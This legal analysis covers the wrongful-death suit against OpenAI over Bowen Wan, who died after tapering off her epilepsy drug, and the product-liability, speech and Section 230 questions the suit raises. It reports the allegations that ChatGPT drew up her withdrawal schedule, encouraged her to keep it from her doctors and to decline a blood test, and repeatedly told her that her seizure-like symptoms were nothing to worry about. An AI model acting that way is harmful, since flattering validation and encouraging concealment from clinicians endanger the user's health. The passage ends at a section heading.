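# Legal claims in the Wan family's wrongful-death suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

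## What the Wan family alleges and whom it sues

Bowen Wan was a software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy. She died in February 2026, at 31, a few weeks after she began reducing her dose of the drug that controlled her seizures. She had worked out the schedule for reducing it with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. On October 27, 2026, her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court, a state trial court. They allege that ChatGPT designed her withdrawal from the drug and coached her to hide it from her doctors, and that she died as a result.

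The drug was lamotrigine, a common anti-seizure medicine, and Wan's dose was 400 milligrams a day. Doctors normally taper patients off such drugs, lowering the dose in steps, because stopping too fast can bring seizures back, sometimes worse than before. The medical examiner recorded the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, or SUDEP. Wan's version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024 and removed from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026.

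Most public information about the case comes from the complaint, in which the parents' lawyers set out their version of events, and from the New York Times, which reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT. Its reporter Teddy Rosenbluth described the review in an article that also ran in The Straits Times as *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). The messages are good evidence of what Wan typed and how ChatGPT replied, but they are much weaker evidence of how many pills she took, and they cannot establish why she died. The suit's account of why she died is so far only an allegation, which no court had tested when the suit became public, as EconoTimes noted in *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

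### Before the taper

Doctors diagnosed Wan with epilepsy when she was 14, according to *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026), a report in the Swedish business paper Realtid. One drug controlled it for more than a decade and then stopped working. *Девушка доверилась советам ChatGPT о приеме лекарств. Это стоило ей жизни* (2026), ИноСМИ's Russian version of an article by Rosenbluth, reports that other drugs failed, the seizures sometimes came more than once a day, and her doctors began to consider brain surgery. In 2021 she went on medical leave from Amazon, where she had worked since leaving university in 2019. She feared having a seizure in front of strangers and seldom left her apartment except to buy groceries. She talked easily about her illness only with her parents, who spoke to her by phone from China.

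Colliander reports that lamotrigine had reduced her seizures to a few a month. Nicholas Poolos, her epilepsy specialist at UW Medicine in Seattle, told the New York Times that it would have been malpractice for him to take away a drug that was so plainly working. The parents' case relies heavily on the drug's effectiveness. If it had been failing, a plan to stop taking it would have seemed reasonable to discuss, though risky.

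Wan started using ChatGPT in 2023, at first for relationship advice and help with health insurance and disability paperwork. By 2025 she was sending an average of more than 1,500 messages a week, and some conversations ran for hours into the night. In March 2025 she told the chatbot that she was starting to think of it as a friend. She phoned her parents less often. These details come from the newspaper's reporting and its review of her messages, not from the lawyers' account.

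The messages also include an episode from May 2025 that seems similar to the later one, although it concerned a different medicine. A doctor had recently put Wan on an antidepressant, and she asked ChatGPT how much it would affect her thinking and her work as an engineer. She wanted to return to Amazon and could not take anything that interfered with writing code. ChatGPT said she should talk to her doctor about switching to a drug with milder cognitive side effects. She then asked it which drug was best, had it compare drugs and doses, and used it to word a careful request to Poolos.

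Poolos agreed to the switch but was puzzled that she wanted such a low dose, and told her it was unlikely to work. He later said he had not known that ChatGPT was involved in the request. Wan pasted his reply into the chat. In ИноСМИ's version of the exchange, ChatGPT offered to draft an answer and told her that the doctor could prescribe whatever dose he thought right, while she could start with small doses at her own discretion. When she asked whether she could split the tablets herself once she had them and not tell him, ChatGPT answered yes.

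OpenAI can point out that ChatGPT referred her to a doctor at the start of that conversation. The parents can respond that by the end, after the doctor had given his opinion, ChatGPT had supplied a way around it. On that occasion, hiding the dose was Wan's own idea, and ChatGPT approved it when she asked. The full log could show whether the same is true of the lamotrigine plan, which bears on how a jury would divide the blame.

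### The lay-off and the plan

Amazon notified Wan on her 31st birthday, in November 2025, that it was laying her off. She was one of about 14,000 corporate employees affected by cuts announced in October. According to 凤凰网's *“华人女工程师癫痫离世”背后* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, she had become eligible only a month earlier, after waiting three and a half years, to file the final application for a green card, which grants US permanent residence. That application still needed an American employer's backing. US rules generally give foreign workers whose status depends on their job up to 60 days after the job ends to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave.

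She therefore needed interviews soon. 凤凰网 reports that, according to the complaint, Wan feared her epilepsy medicine was affecting her thinking and speech, and that she would fail the interviews and lose her chance at the green card as a result. She took the problem to ChatGPT. Her father gave a similar account to the New York Times, saying that she thought the drug slowed her speech and thoughts, and that she believed her doctors did not care how the side effects affected her life.

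In January 2026 ChatGPT produced schedules that would take her from 400 milligrams a day to nothing within weeks. The parents describe a taper of roughly 25 days and allege that no doctor had recommended it, according to KIRO 7's *Seattle woman’s family sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT coached her off medication* (2026), a Seattle television report. Counting back 25 days from her last message, on February 11, puts the start in mid-January.

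The complaint's most damaging allegation is that ChatGPT urged her not to mention the plan at a medical appointment near the end of that month. Her doctor wanted a blood test, which would have shown how much lamotrigine was in her body. Wan declined it, and ChatGPT praised her for declining. Colliander reports these events as part of what the parents allege. If the log confirms them, they matter because a doctor with the right information could have stopped the taper at that appointment.

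Within days of starting the taper, Wan described confusion, gaps in time and episodes that resembled her earlier seizures. ChatGPT attributed them to her brain adjusting. The New York Times counted at least 158 times that she expressed worry, or more than six a day if all of them fell within the 25 days. In one reply, ChatGPT told her she had absolutely no reason to worry.

Early in February, Wan told her father, Qun Wan, by phone that she was cutting her dose. He says that he begged her to listen to her doctors, that they argued, and that she then went silent for at least two minutes. He thought this seizure was lasting longer than earlier ones and kept calling her name. In the log of the next day's messages, Wan told ChatGPT that she had heard her father's voice but struggled to make out the words, and then could not answer him. She wondered, in Chinese, whether it was perhaps not so serious.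 ChatGPT replied that she did not need to worry so much about her health.

In the Russian text, Wan told her father during that phone call that she was splitting tablets to cut her usual dose *by* a quarter. But an even taper that began in mid-January would by then have left her taking closer to a quarter *of* it. She may have understated the cut to calm him, or a preposition may have been mistranslated. Experts on both sides will want to establish her actual dose on each day, and her own reports of it are part of the evidence.

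In her last message, on February 11, Wan asked ChatGPT about a pain in her head, and ChatGPT answered that the pain was not dangerous. Colliander writes that her body was in the apartment until February 14 and that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o the day after she died, which puts her death on about February 12. An autopsy found lamotrigine in her blood at about a fifth of the lowest level at which it normally works.

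### The parents, their lawyers and the defendants

The plaintiffs are Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu, whose only child was Bowen. Schenk Law Firm represents them, and its lawyer Benjamin Schenk speaks publicly about the case. In a press release, he argued that ChatGPT practiced medicine by diagnosing Bowen, writing her a dose-by-dose schedule and changing it when she had seizures. The reporting on the messages is less definite, describing episodes *like* her earlier seizures. Schenk is entitled to conclude that they were seizures, but he will need a neurologist to support that claim.

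The parents are suing OpenAI, three related companies and Altman personally. Plaintiffs commonly sue several companies in a group because one may have developed the product, another may have sold it and a third may hold the money. If they leave one out, they risk being told they sued the wrong company. Tech Observer describes a different suit over harm from ChatGPT that names Altman and four companies: OpenAI, Inc. (now the OpenAI Foundation), OpenAI OpCo, LLC, OpenAI Holdings, LLC and OpenAI Group PBC. The Wan suit also names four companies, and they may well be the same ones, but the published count alone does not prove it.

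The parents allege violations of California law, although their daughter lived and died in Washington State. They can easily justify suing OpenAI in San Francisco, where the company has its headquarters, but California law may not govern every question in the case. OpenAI could ask the judge to apply Washington law to some of them.

### What the complaint has to do

A complaint opens a civil case. In California it must state the facts the plaintiffs rely on and what they want from the court, usually money. It is not evidence, and the plaintiffs alone choose which messages to quote and how much of each to include.

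The facts have to support at least one cause of action, a legal ground for suing that has a fixed list of elements. For negligence, for example, the plaintiffs must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was real. If any element is missing, the claim fails. Lawyers therefore plead several causes of action on the same facts so that the case survives if one fails, although the plaintiffs cannot collect twice for the same loss.

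Colliander identifies these grounds in the Wan complaint:

- negligence through the unlawful practice of medicine and of psychology
- product liability
- failure to warn, meaning that OpenAI did not tell users of a risk it knew of or could have known of
- wrongful death, the relatives' own claim for what they lost when she died

He introduces them with the Swedish for "among other things", so the list is partial. It also doesn't show how the lawyers numbered the claims, so medicine and psychology could be one count or two. Two other reports confirm parts of the list. EconoTimes mentions the product-liability claims, and Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes the medical theory that ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine without a license when it designed the tapering schedule. The parents also cite OpenAI's published rules for its models. They argue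 that these rules let a user get the system to drop its restriction on medical advice, but not its restriction on reproducing copyrighted text.

Similar cases don't show what the remaining counts are, because each plaintiff chooses which claims to bring. The suit that Tech Observer describes, brought by a different plaintiff, has six causes of action, including one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Wan's parents may not have pleaded the same ones.

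The parents' confirmed claims are all for money. A wrongful-death claim compensates relatives for lost support and companionship. The complaint should not state a dollar amount, because California bars plaintiffs in injury and death cases from including one; a defendant who wants the figure has to request it separately. Plaintiffs in this kind of case often also ask for punitive damages or a court order that would change the product, but neither request is confirmed here.

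OpenAI's first chance to attack the complaint is a demurrer, a motion arguing that a complaint states no valid claim even if every fact in it is true. In ruling on it, the judge would assume that ChatGPT wrote the schedule, that it told Wan to keep quiet at her appointment, and that the taper killed her. The judge would not have to accept the lawyers' legal labels, such as the assertion that this amounts to practicing medicine. A demurrer can challenge each count separately, and a judge who upholds one often lets the plaintiffs rewrite the complaint. Any claims that survive go forward, but the parents would still have to prove them. Plaintiffs in California can start demanding documents and testimony soon after they serve the summons, and a pending demurrer does not by itself stop them.

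### Coordinated Proceeding No. 5431

The Wan suit followed seven similar cases against OpenAI, which the Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group, and the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm, filed in California state courts on November 6, 2025. Some plaintiffs were families of people who had died by suicide after using GPT-4o; others were survivors who said the model had induced delusions in them.

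Eight days later the Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state's courts, stamped a petition concerning these cases. *In re: ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation* (Bergman, Jain, Wiley and colleagues, 2025) lists first the suit by Christopher and Alicia Shamblin, the parents of Zane Shamblin. Such petitions use a California procedure that lets a single judge take over lawsuits that share a question of fact or law but are pending in different courts. To decide whether coordination makes sense, a judge weighs the convenience of the parties and witnesses, how far each case has progressed and the risk of contradictory rulings. These cases became Judicial Council Coordinated Proceeding No. 5431, in San Francisco.

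Unlike a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, a coordinated proceeding lets each family keep its own case, with its own facts and damages and, in principle, its own trial. The families share a judge and usually a timetable for motions and the exchange of evidence. The disadvantage for Wan's parents is that the judge may decide major legal questions, such as whether ChatGPT counts as a product, on the facts of another family's case. The petition's caption also refers to psychological harm, which does not easily describe the case of a woman who died after reducing a seizure drug.

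Colliander reported on October 28, one day after the family filed suit, that the Wan case had joined the coordinated proceeding. A later case normally joins through a request that the other parties have time to oppose, so his report may describe where the family's lawyers placed the suit rather than an order from the judge. The difference probably matters little in practice, since a GPT-4o death case against the same company is a natural candidate for coordination.

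### OpenAI's response

In a statement to the New York Times, OpenAI called the case incredibly heartbreaking and said that it involved an older version of ChatGPT and that newer models are better at recognizing acute situations. At least as Colliander reports the statement, OpenAI did not dispute the messages.

This is a weak defense. The claims concern the model Wan used in January and February 2026, and a better successor does not make that model safe. The word "acute" also fits the facts poorly. Some moments in the log looked like emergencies, especially the silence on the phone, but the plan was a day-by-day taper that ran for more than three weeks, which the parents describe as rapid. A system that is good at spotting a crisis might still help a user draw up a dosing schedule.

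OpenAI's argument in another lawsuit is a better clue to its legal position. Colliander notes that the company argues there that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and cannot practice law. OpenAI could easily make the same argument about medicine. A California defendant ordinarily has 30 days after receiving a complaint to answer it or demur, although the judge in a coordinated proceeding can set a different schedule for all parties.

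## Whether a chatbot's answer is a product or speech

EconoTimes counts eight claims in the Wan complaint. The product-liability claims require the parents to prove the least. Under strict product liability, a company must pay for harm caused by a defective product it sells, even if it took every possible care. The parents would still have to show that ChatGPT had a defect and that the defect led to their daughter's death.

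Strict liability covers only products. American courts have generally not applied it to services, words or ideas, and Bowen Wan got words from ChatGPT. A judge can rule on whether ChatGPT is a product before anyone testifies about how OpenAI built it, so OpenAI's lawyers will probably argue that issue first.

OpenAI and Altman also have two broader defenses. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute, protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. Either defense could defeat both the negligence and the product claims. If a court ruled only that ChatGPT is not a product, the parents could still try to prove negligence.

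### The mushroom guide

OpenAI's best precedent on the product question is probably the Ninth Circuit's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two mushroom enthusiasts bought *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to help them find edible wild mushrooms. In 1988 they relied on its descriptions, ate what they had picked and became critically ill. Both needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book. A trial judge ruled for Putnam without a trial, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, agreed.

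The appeals judges distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas, which are not. They reasoned that product law developed around tangible things such as tires, cars and insecticides. Manufacturers who face liability without fault may innovate less, and the judges thought society could tolerate that. They found it much more disturbing that the same liability might lead writers to keep their ideas to themselves. The mushroom pickers proposed a narrower rule covering only instructions for dangerous physical activities. The judges rejected it because they saw no clear line between a book on how to exercise and a book on how to live well.

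Their opinion also cites earlier cases that seem closer to Wan's. In one, a nursing student was injured after trying a constipation remedy from a textbook. In another, a reader of *The Last Chance Diet* died of complications from the diet. Courts held in both cases that the text was not a product.

The judges took the mushroom pickers' comparison to aeronautical charts more seriously. Other courts had already treated such charts as products, and the pickers argued that a field guide, like a chart, depicts natural features for people doing something hazardous. The Ninth Circuit answered that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas the encyclopedia was like a book about how to use a compass. It added that software might also count as a product if it fails to yield the result its makers designed it for. The court made that remark in passing in a case about a book, so it isn't binding,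 but the parents' lawyers will surely quote it.

*Winter* as a whole does not bind the San Francisco judge either, because it is a federal court's reading of California law, and a California trial judge has to follow California's own appellate courts. One of those courts had ruled on charts six years before *Winter*.

### The missing hill

On a snowy night in December 1972, a Lockheed jet approaching Adirondack Airport in New York hit a hillside, killing everyone aboard. The plane was flying at about 2,140 feet. Johnson Hill, the highest point in the area at 2,257 feet, was missing from the approach chart, which showed a 1,991-foot hill nearby. The plane's owner, Fluor, sued the chart's maker, Jeppesen. The trial judge accepted that the chart was a product but kept the strict liability claim from the jury because he believed strict liability applied only to things dangerous in themselves,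 such as explosives. The jury put all the blame on the crew.

In *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1985), the California Court of Appeal reversed the judgment. The judges thought it more useful to ask whether the reasons for strict liability applied to Jeppesen's flight chart than to rely on the dictionary definition of "product". The main reasons were to protect people who cannot protect themselves and to spread the cost of their injuries across society. Both reasons applied to a company that sold charts by the thousand to anyone who flew.

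This helps the parents in two ways. The chart was defective because it left out information, so an error of content can make a product defective in California. And a test based on purposes works equally well for software and paper.

It could also weaken their argument. The court relied on *Saloomey v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1983), a federal decision about the same company's charts. *Saloomey* emphasized that the charts were mass-produced and contrasted them with data supplied under "individually-tailored service arrangements", which might not be a product.

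### A schedule for one patient

Wan's taper has something in common with both the chart and the book. It consisted of doses and dates, which she could follow without forming any view about epilepsy. Her one good way to check them was to ask a doctor, and the parents allege that ChatGPT advised her against that. The *Winter* judges wanted to protect the exchange of ideas and had in mind authors who write for the public. A dosing schedule contributes very little to that exchange, and this one was written for a single reader.

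The plan also looks like a service because it was written for one reader. According to EconoTimes, the complaint dates the plan from January 16 and describes a reduction from Wan's own dose to zero. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026) reports a further allegation that ChatGPT later sped up the reductions. A doctor does much the same for a patient, and California does not apply strict liability to professional services. In *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1985), the California Supreme Court exempted pharmacies from strict liability even though they supply a physical drug, because the court regarded filling a prescription as mainly a service.

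So the parents' theories conflict. Their claim about unlicensed medicine depends on ChatGPT having acted like Wan's doctor, and the better they prove that, the less the schedule looks like a product. Other plaintiffs have the same problem. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), in a separate suit against OpenAI, describes ChatGPT's medical advice as both personalized and inaccurate. California lets plaintiffs plead conflicting theories, so the conflict will not defeat the complaint, though it could be awkward at trial.

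The parents' best response is to argue that the product is GPT-4o and the schedule is only its output. OpenAI built one model and offered it to a mass market. A compass also gives hikers different readings depending on where they stand, but that doesn't make each reading a tailored service.

The compass analogy is limited because a compass has one function, and a wrong reading is easy to recognize. GPT-4o was meant to give a useful reply to almost anything, so OpenAI could argue that the model worked as intended when a user asked for a schedule and got one. The parents therefore need a standard outside the model itself for what it should have done. In *Fluor*, that standard came from Jeppesen's own production manual, which required staff to chart the highest points. OpenAI's published rules for its models could serve the same purpose.

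### Suing over the design

The *Winter* judges were protecting ideas, and the usual reply in the chatbot cases is that the plaintiffs are suing over how engineers built the software, not over ideas. The Wan family's lawyer has made a version of this argument. WPXI quotes him as saying that the model used what people told it to present itself as a comforting, knowledgeable and "warm guide".

Lawyers in the coordinated ChatGPT cases make the point in more detail. Tech Justice Law's *Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a case page about a man who developed delusions, lists the GPT-4o features they blame: tracking past conversations, mirroring users' emotions, following up to prolong engagement, and responding with affection and flattery. None of these is an opinion, medical or otherwise, and OpenAI could have left them out.

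The safeguards are part of the design too. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their allegation that the company could detect and stop dangerous conversations and already used this technology against people seeking copyrighted material. The Wan complaint makes a similar comparison with copyright. The argument is that if OpenAI can build a barrier for one purpose, leaving it out elsewhere is an engineering decision.

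Some courts have accepted design claims against software. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, after their sons died in a car that had been traveling at more than 100 miles an hour. The parents blamed the filter and the app's reward system, and their claim did not depend on the content of any message.

Judges disagree, however, about whether features like these turn a platform into a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should hold that they do. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed the product-liability claims against several social media companies but let a negligence claim go ahead. A month later Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was handling similar suits in federal court, examined the platforms feature by feature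 and allowed product claims over some features, including weak parental controls. Kuhl's ruling is more worrying for Wan's parents because she was applying California law and, as their own judge will be, is a California trial judge in charge of a coordinated proceeding. OpenAI will certainly cite her decision, though it does not bind another trial judge.

The design argument also fits the Wan case less well than it fits some others. A company can add parental controls without deciding what anyone may read. In the Wan case the danger was the schedule, and the obvious remedy, requiring ChatGPT to refuse to write one or to insist on involving a doctor, is a rule about content. ChatGPT could still have written the same schedule if OpenAI had removed the flattery and the memory.

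The parents can answer that the warmth kept her on it. She kept raising worries, and WPXI, citing the New York Times review, reports that ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them but mostly did not. A model that OpenAI had trained to be agreeable might well behave like that. But the parents would need internal company evidence to show that this tendency, rather than a gap in the model's medical knowledge, explains the replies. They can also fall back on *Fluor*, where the whole complaint was about what the chart showed.

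### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling on a chatbot came from a federal court in Florida in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, took his own life. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) lists product liability, negligence, wrongful death and violations of Florida's consumer-protection law among her claims. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit, but she let most of it proceed.

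Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions within it. One alleged defect was that the company did not check users' ages. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects, so the claims could proceed even though the harm came through words.

The company had also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, partly because users have a right to receive it. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights. But she said she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech at that stage, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

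Conway left open whether a chatbot's output is speech until there was a fuller record, so the headline "product, not speech" overstates her ruling. That record was never developed because the company and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle. Her decision is also one trial judge's application of Florida law, and a California judge can adopt its reasoning but doesn't have to. OpenAI would argue that Wan's schedule falls under the exception for ideas and expressions.

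OpenAI could make a better speech argument than Character Technologies did. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as a form of expression. OpenAI publishes long rules on how its models should respond and trains the models to follow them, which looks at least as much like editing as arranging a feed does. Users could also lose out, because companies that had to pay for every harmful medical answer might stop giving medical answers, including the useful ones.

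One reply comes from Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wondered in a separate opinion in *Moody* whether the protection weakens when a company lets an AI system make the choices. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that a California federal judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that predictive algorithms that show "interesting" content are not protected speech. That ruling helps the parents only a little, because it concerns algorithms that select posts, while a chatbot writes sentences.

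*Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) may help the parents more. A Los Angeles radio station ran a contest in which teenagers raced to reach a traveling disc jockey, and two of them caused a fatal crash. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station, even though it had only broadcast words. The Ninth Circuit distinguished *Weirum* in the mushroom case, saying that a book publisher's role bore no resemblance to the station's. ChatGPT's alleged role was closer to that of the station, which broadcast updates as the chase went on. The parents say ChatGPT answered Wan's worries and adjusted her doses over several weeks.

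The First Amendment could matter most when the court considers a remedy. EconoTimes reports that the parents want compensatory and punitive damages as well as court-ordered changes to ChatGPT's medical-advice safeguards. A judge who allowed the damages claim might still hesitate to order those changes, because the order would regulate what ChatGPT tells everyone in the future rather than respond to one death.

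### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

Coordinated Proceeding No. 5431 is the natural place for California to settle whether ChatGPT is a product. The San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order of February 3, combined suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco. There were twelve, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Despite the proceeding's official title, the order concerned coordination and did not decide that question. The title is better for Wan's parents than the one in the lawyers' petition, which referred to psychological harm.

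In late May, lawyers were still writing about the outcome as a future event. The subtitle of the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes the litigation as the case that will rewrite product-liability law for AI.

The estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself sued OpenAI in the Northern District of California, while the mother's estate sued in state court. On April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal suit continue because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve its claims, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*. The ruling did not address whether a chatbot's answer is a product or speech, but it leaves a second court that could reach its own view on that question.

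### Section 230 and who wrote the schedule

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a patient posts a reckless schedule for tapering off a drug on a health forum, an injured reader can generally sue the patient but not the forum. The protection reaches well beyond forums. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a California federal judge dismissed claims that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe while allowing many crypto-scam apps into it. The judge found that Section 230 barred the claims, though the plaintiffs may rewrite their complaint.

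In Wan's case, it is hard to identify anyone other than OpenAI who provided the information. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. GPT-4o composed the schedule, and OpenAI built and ran GPT-4o.

OpenAI can argue that other people supplied the raw material, since outsiders wrote the text the model learned from and Wan herself typed in the drug, the dose and the goal. ChatGPT would then resemble a search engine that shows an extract from a web page. That comparison would work fairly well if ChatGPT had copied a taper table from a medical site, but much less well for a schedule that, according to the parents, it drew up for one woman and changed as she went along. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit denied immunity to websites that contribute materially to what makes content unlawful.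 Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked during a Supreme Court argument in 2023 that AI-generated content would fall outside that immunity. His remark has no legal force, because he made it from the bench in a case about YouTube recommendations, but it suggests that OpenAI could not count on support even from a conservative judge.

This defense conflicts somewhat with the First Amendment one, because OpenAI has to argue that the words came from others to use Section 230, but that they express its own choices to claim speech rights of its own. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that a platform's recommendations were its own speech and therefore not protected by Section 230. OpenAI can reduce the risk by relying on its users' right to receive information, as Character Technologies did.

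OpenAI has raised Section 230 in at least one ChatGPT death case, arguing in its response to the Raine suit that the statute blocked the family's claims, NBC News reported in November 2025. Listing a defense at that stage mostly keeps it available for later, and the company may prefer other arguments. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a Florida suit over a university shooting, OpenAI says it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn. The knowledge argument would be harder to make here because Wan discussed the taper with ChatGPT throughout.

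Kuhl's handling of the social media cases gives some idea of how a California judge might approach Section 230. She rejected the argument that the statute barred the claims entirely, and in a later order she decided which platform features could serve as a basis for liability. When Meta raised the statute again before the trial of a plaintiff known as K.G.M., she referred the company to her earlier rulings. OpenAI's position under Section 230 is weaker than that of the social media companies, which were at least hosting other people's posts.

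### If ChatGPT is not a product

In a typical ChatGPT death suit, only some of the counts depend on whether ChatGPT is a product. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads design defect and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. It adds claims under the Unfair Competition Law (California's statute on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices) and for wrongful death, and a survival claim, which is the dead person's own claim carried on by a successor. The Wan claims that reporters have identified would fare roughly as follows.

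| Claim in the Wan suit | If a court holds that ChatGPT is not a product |
|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Fails |
| Failure to warn | Fails as strict liability; can continue as negligence |
| Negligence through the unlawful practice of medicine and psychology | Continues, since it treats ChatGPT's advice as a service |
| Wrongful death | Continues as long as one underlying claim does |

The warning claim is the least secure of those that could continue. The mushroom pickers also argued that Putnam should have warned readers not to rely fully on the book, and the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument. The court reasoned that a publisher could not know what to warn about without checking the contents, which publishers have no duty to do. That reasoning fits OpenAI poorly because OpenAI made the model and could test it, whereas Putnam bought finished copies of a British book.

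Plaintiffs' lawyers have been preparing for a loss on the product question by including claims that don't require a chatbot's answer to be a product. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a negligence count based on California's Business Code and another for negligent undertaking, the careless performance of a task that a defendant has taken on. In May 2026 the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, sued over an overdose that they blame on ChatGPT's advice about mixing drugs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) describes their claims, which include negligence and violations of the Unfair Competition Law and a state rule against AI that poses as a source of licensed medical advice.

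Losing strict liability would still make the Wans' case harder. Under one California test for a design defect, once plaintiffs show that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In a negligence case, the plaintiffs have to prove that the company acted unreasonably. In *Fluor*, the Court of Appeal sent the case back so that Fluor could try strict liability, even though the jury had found that Jeppesen was not negligent.

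A plaintiff can still win on negligence without a product-liability claim. In March 2026, after Kuhl had thrown out the product-liability claims in K.G.M.'s case, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users.

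## Defective design and failure to warn

Even if a California court treats GPT-4o as a product, Bowen Wan's parents must prove more than harm to win their product claims. They need to prove either a design defect (a flaw that makes every copy of the model unreasonably dangerous) or a failure to warn users.

### Two tests for a design defect

California's design-defect rules grew out of *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), in which the state Supreme Court gave plaintiffs two ways to prove a defect. Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader on a building site when the machine began to tip on sloping ground. He scrambled out, and falling lumber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had stabilizing legs, a roll bar and seat belts.

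Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors weigh these factors:

- how serious the danger is
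- how likely the danger is to occur
- whether a safer design was feasible
- how much a safer design would cost
- what drawbacks a safer design would have for the product and its users

The court put the burden of proof on manufacturers because they hold most of the technical evidence. Many other states make the plaintiff prove that a reasonable safer design existed. In Washington State, where Wan lived and died, the plaintiff has the burden of proof on risks and benefits, so OpenAI has a good reason to ask the judge to apply Washington law.

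*Soule v. General Motors* (1994) restricted the consumer expectations test. A skidding car hit Terri Soule's Camaro, and a front wheel broke loose and drove the floor of the car into her ankles. The California Supreme Court held that jurors may rely on consumer expectations only when everyday experience tells them that a design is unsafe. Drivers know that a car shouldn't explode while idling at a stoplight, but a claim about how a wheel assembly should behave in a collision at a particular angle requires experts and the risk-benefit test. The jury had wrongly been instructed on consumer expectations, but Soule kept her $1.65 million award because the court thought the error hadn't affected the verdict.

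### What people expect of a chatbot

Of the parents' claims, the alleged advice to hide the taper best fits the consumer test. Jurors can decide without training in machine learning that a chatbot shouldn't tell a patient with epilepsy to keep a drug change from her doctor. 凤凰网's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026) describes another exchange that they might judge the same way. After Wan had stopped the drug, she asked whether she should restart it and taper more slowly. ChatGPT told her to keep her dose at zero the next day.

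The pace of the taper is a weaker candidate. According to EconoTimes, the Food and Drug Administration's 2025 label for lamotrigine calls for reducing the dose by about half each week over at least two weeks, so a 25-day plan is slower than the minimum. OpenAI will surely show the label to the jury. The parents can answer that the label covers how to stop the drug after a doctor has decided to stop it, and that a doctor would have reconsidered when the patient reported gaps in time.

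OpenAI could also argue that ordinary people have no settled expectations of a product this new, and that anyone who has used ChatGPT has seen it make mistakes. But some users trusted it completely. Samuel Nelson, the student whose parents blame ChatGPT for his fatal overdose, once told his mother that it "had to be right" because it had access to everything on the internet, according to the family's complaint (reported by the marketing news site PPC Land, 2026). A jury would have to decide whether this teenager's belief was typical.

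The consumer-expectations test gives the parents a reason to sue over particular replies, which laypeople can judge. But the replies are the part of ChatGPT that looks most like speech and least like a product. Memory and training methods look more like product features, but jurors would need experts to explain what they did, which under *Soule* points to the risk-benefit test. The parents will probably ask the judge to let the jury use both tests.

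### The features that lawyers blame

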